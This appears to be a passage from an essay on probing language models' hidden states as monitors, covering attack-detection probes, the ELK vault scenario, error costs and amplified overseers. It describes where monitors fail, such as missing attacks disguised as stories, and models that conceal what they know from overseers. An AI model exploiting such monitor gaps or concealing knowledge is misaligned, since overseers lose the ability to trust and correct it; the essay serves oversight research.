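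The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If a malicious request of 100 tokens sits in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, it makes up about one part in 9,000 of the average. A windowed probe avoids this dilution by using the score of the highest-scoring window. But no classifier was good at everything. The windowed probe missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent.

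The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent would produce about 70 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the uncertain ones, about 8 percent. The combination had a lower error than either alone, at about one fiftieth of the language model's cost, although the margins of error were wide.

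Many of the choices that make these probes good monitors would weaken a claim about what Gemini knows. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. Each additional attempt is another chance to find a probe that works out the answer by itself. That is harmless in a monitor that developers test on separate data, and the paper's conclusions don't depend on whether Gemini recognizes an attack as an attack.

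Attributing knowledge to a model requires evidence about the model itself. Christiano and colleagues give informal criteria for saying that a model knew better than its answer. The question must be unambiguous, and the model must understand how people use the words in it. Some feature of the model's computation must also correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation must be responsible for the model's good performance. A probe can help find such a feature, but researchers need experiments that change the feature, such as the deletions and exchanges described earlier, to show that the model's performance depends on it.

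The two purposes are easy to separate for cyberattacks, because experts can label realistic test cases, but harder to separate in the vault. If nobody can test the monitor on undetectable thefts, the main reason to expect it to work on them is that it reads something the predictor has computed. A probe that instead learned to recognize theft from its labels would probably miss the same thefts as the people who labeled the data. An overseer who wants predictions about questions nobody can check therefore needs some of the evidence that attribution requires.

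An overseer can accept a less accurate probe if its mistakes differ from those of her other sources, as Mallen and colleagues point out. They also built a detector that warns when a model's answers may be untrustworthy but doesn't supply the correct answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measures how far a new case departs from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95.

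Training a model against a probe can change what the probe measures, because the training may change how the model represents the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

### What each mistake costs

A weak probe can fail on facts the model knows, and a strong probe can succeed on facts it doesn't know, so how much an overseer can conclude from a result depends on how often each kind of probe makes each mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that she tests 1,000 facts, of which the model knows 500. A weak probe succeeds on 300 of the facts the model knows and 25 of the others. A strong probe succeeds on 475 of the facts the model knows and 250 of the others.

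| Result | Facts with this result | Share the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak probe succeeds | 325 | 92% |
| Weak probe fails | 675 | 30% |
| Strong probe succeeds | 725 | 66% |
| Strong probe fails | 275 | 9% |

With these figures, an overseer learns most when a weak probe succeeds or a strong probe fails. The real error rates are unknown for most properties. A strong probe's failure is also less informative if training often fails to find the best probe in the family, as seems to happen with verbalizers.

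What the overseer should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the vault, approving a plan that the predictor "knows" to be a theft might be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection. She should then inspect whenever the chance that the predictor knows of a theft is above 1 percent. That means inspecting even when a probe fails, because the chance is still 30 percent after a weak probe fails and 9 percent after a strong one does. A strong probe's success is a good reason to inspect, even though the predictor would not know of a theft in about a third of such cases.

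If an overseer wrongly accuses a model of concealing something, developers might retrain it to fix a dishonesty it does not have, or publish a finding that it lied when the probe, not the model, had computed the answer. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed concealment, the overseer needs to be at least 90 percent sure before making one. In the example, only the weak probe's success would make her that sure, and she would still have to rule out that the probe was picking up what people believe rather than what the model knows.

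### An overseer with many assistants

The overseer may be amplified, meaning a person who works with many AI assistants that break hard questions into easier ones, look for evidence and explain what they find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes this approach from relying on a system to generalize from tasks that people can supervise. The two approaches work together for a probe, because the assistants make some uncheckable questions checkable, which provides new labels.

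New labels are most useful for cases that an unaided person would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who tries to fool other people watching the vault and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks only of the 12th, 17th and 90th will conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitated this observer would now be wrong on a labelled case, and so would a probe that read the observer's belief.

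ARC's counterexample is a better simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses as a very thorough person would. Assistants can help the overseer label weaknesses that no unaided person could understand, but the labels still cover only what she understands with their help, so a reporter could simulate the assisted overseer instead. ARC doubts that assistants can explain everything the network predicts with a reasonable amount of resources, because training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can also tell people why they fold that way.

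A probe can reproduce the amplified overseer's conclusions without reasoning as she does, as long as the model's hidden state already represents them. A model that has often interacted with her, or was trained on her judgments, may well represent her conclusions this way.

She can still test for part of the problem by training a probe only on labels that an unaided person could supply, then testing it on questions that unaided people get wrong but that she answered with her assistants' help. A probe that read unaided people's beliefs would fail, while one that read the truth would pass. Passing would show that the probe had generalized beyond what unaided people can judge, but she would have to assume that it also generalizes beyond what she can judge with help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) relies on a similar extrapolation. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality,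 tells the model the quality each time, and in deployment asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would want.

Having many assistants also creates a new problem, because they can train thousands of probes and the overseer has no scores on the unlabelled questions to help her choose among them. If she keeps the probe whose answers seem most reasonable to her, she selects for agreement with what she already believes, just as training on her labels would.

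An overseer could instead have assistants compare a probe's answers across many similar situations, which corresponds to the last of ARC's penalties. If two plans are nearly identical and the probe reports tampering only in the one where a person could see it, she has reason to suspect that the probe tracks visibility. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent. A linear probe could not work this out alone, but it could read a belief that is consistent across all the cases she compares.

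An overseer learns most from a probe when it disagrees with her, because she would see agreement from either a direct translator or a simulator of her judgment. When the probe indicates that the diamond is gone and she believes it is safe, she can send her assistants to look for evidence she missed. If they repeatedly find it, the probe was not tracking her first impressions, and she can use each case they settle as a new label. The probe might still have been tracking what she would believe after a thorough investigation. Such a probe would indicate that the diamond was safe after any theft that no investigation would uncover.
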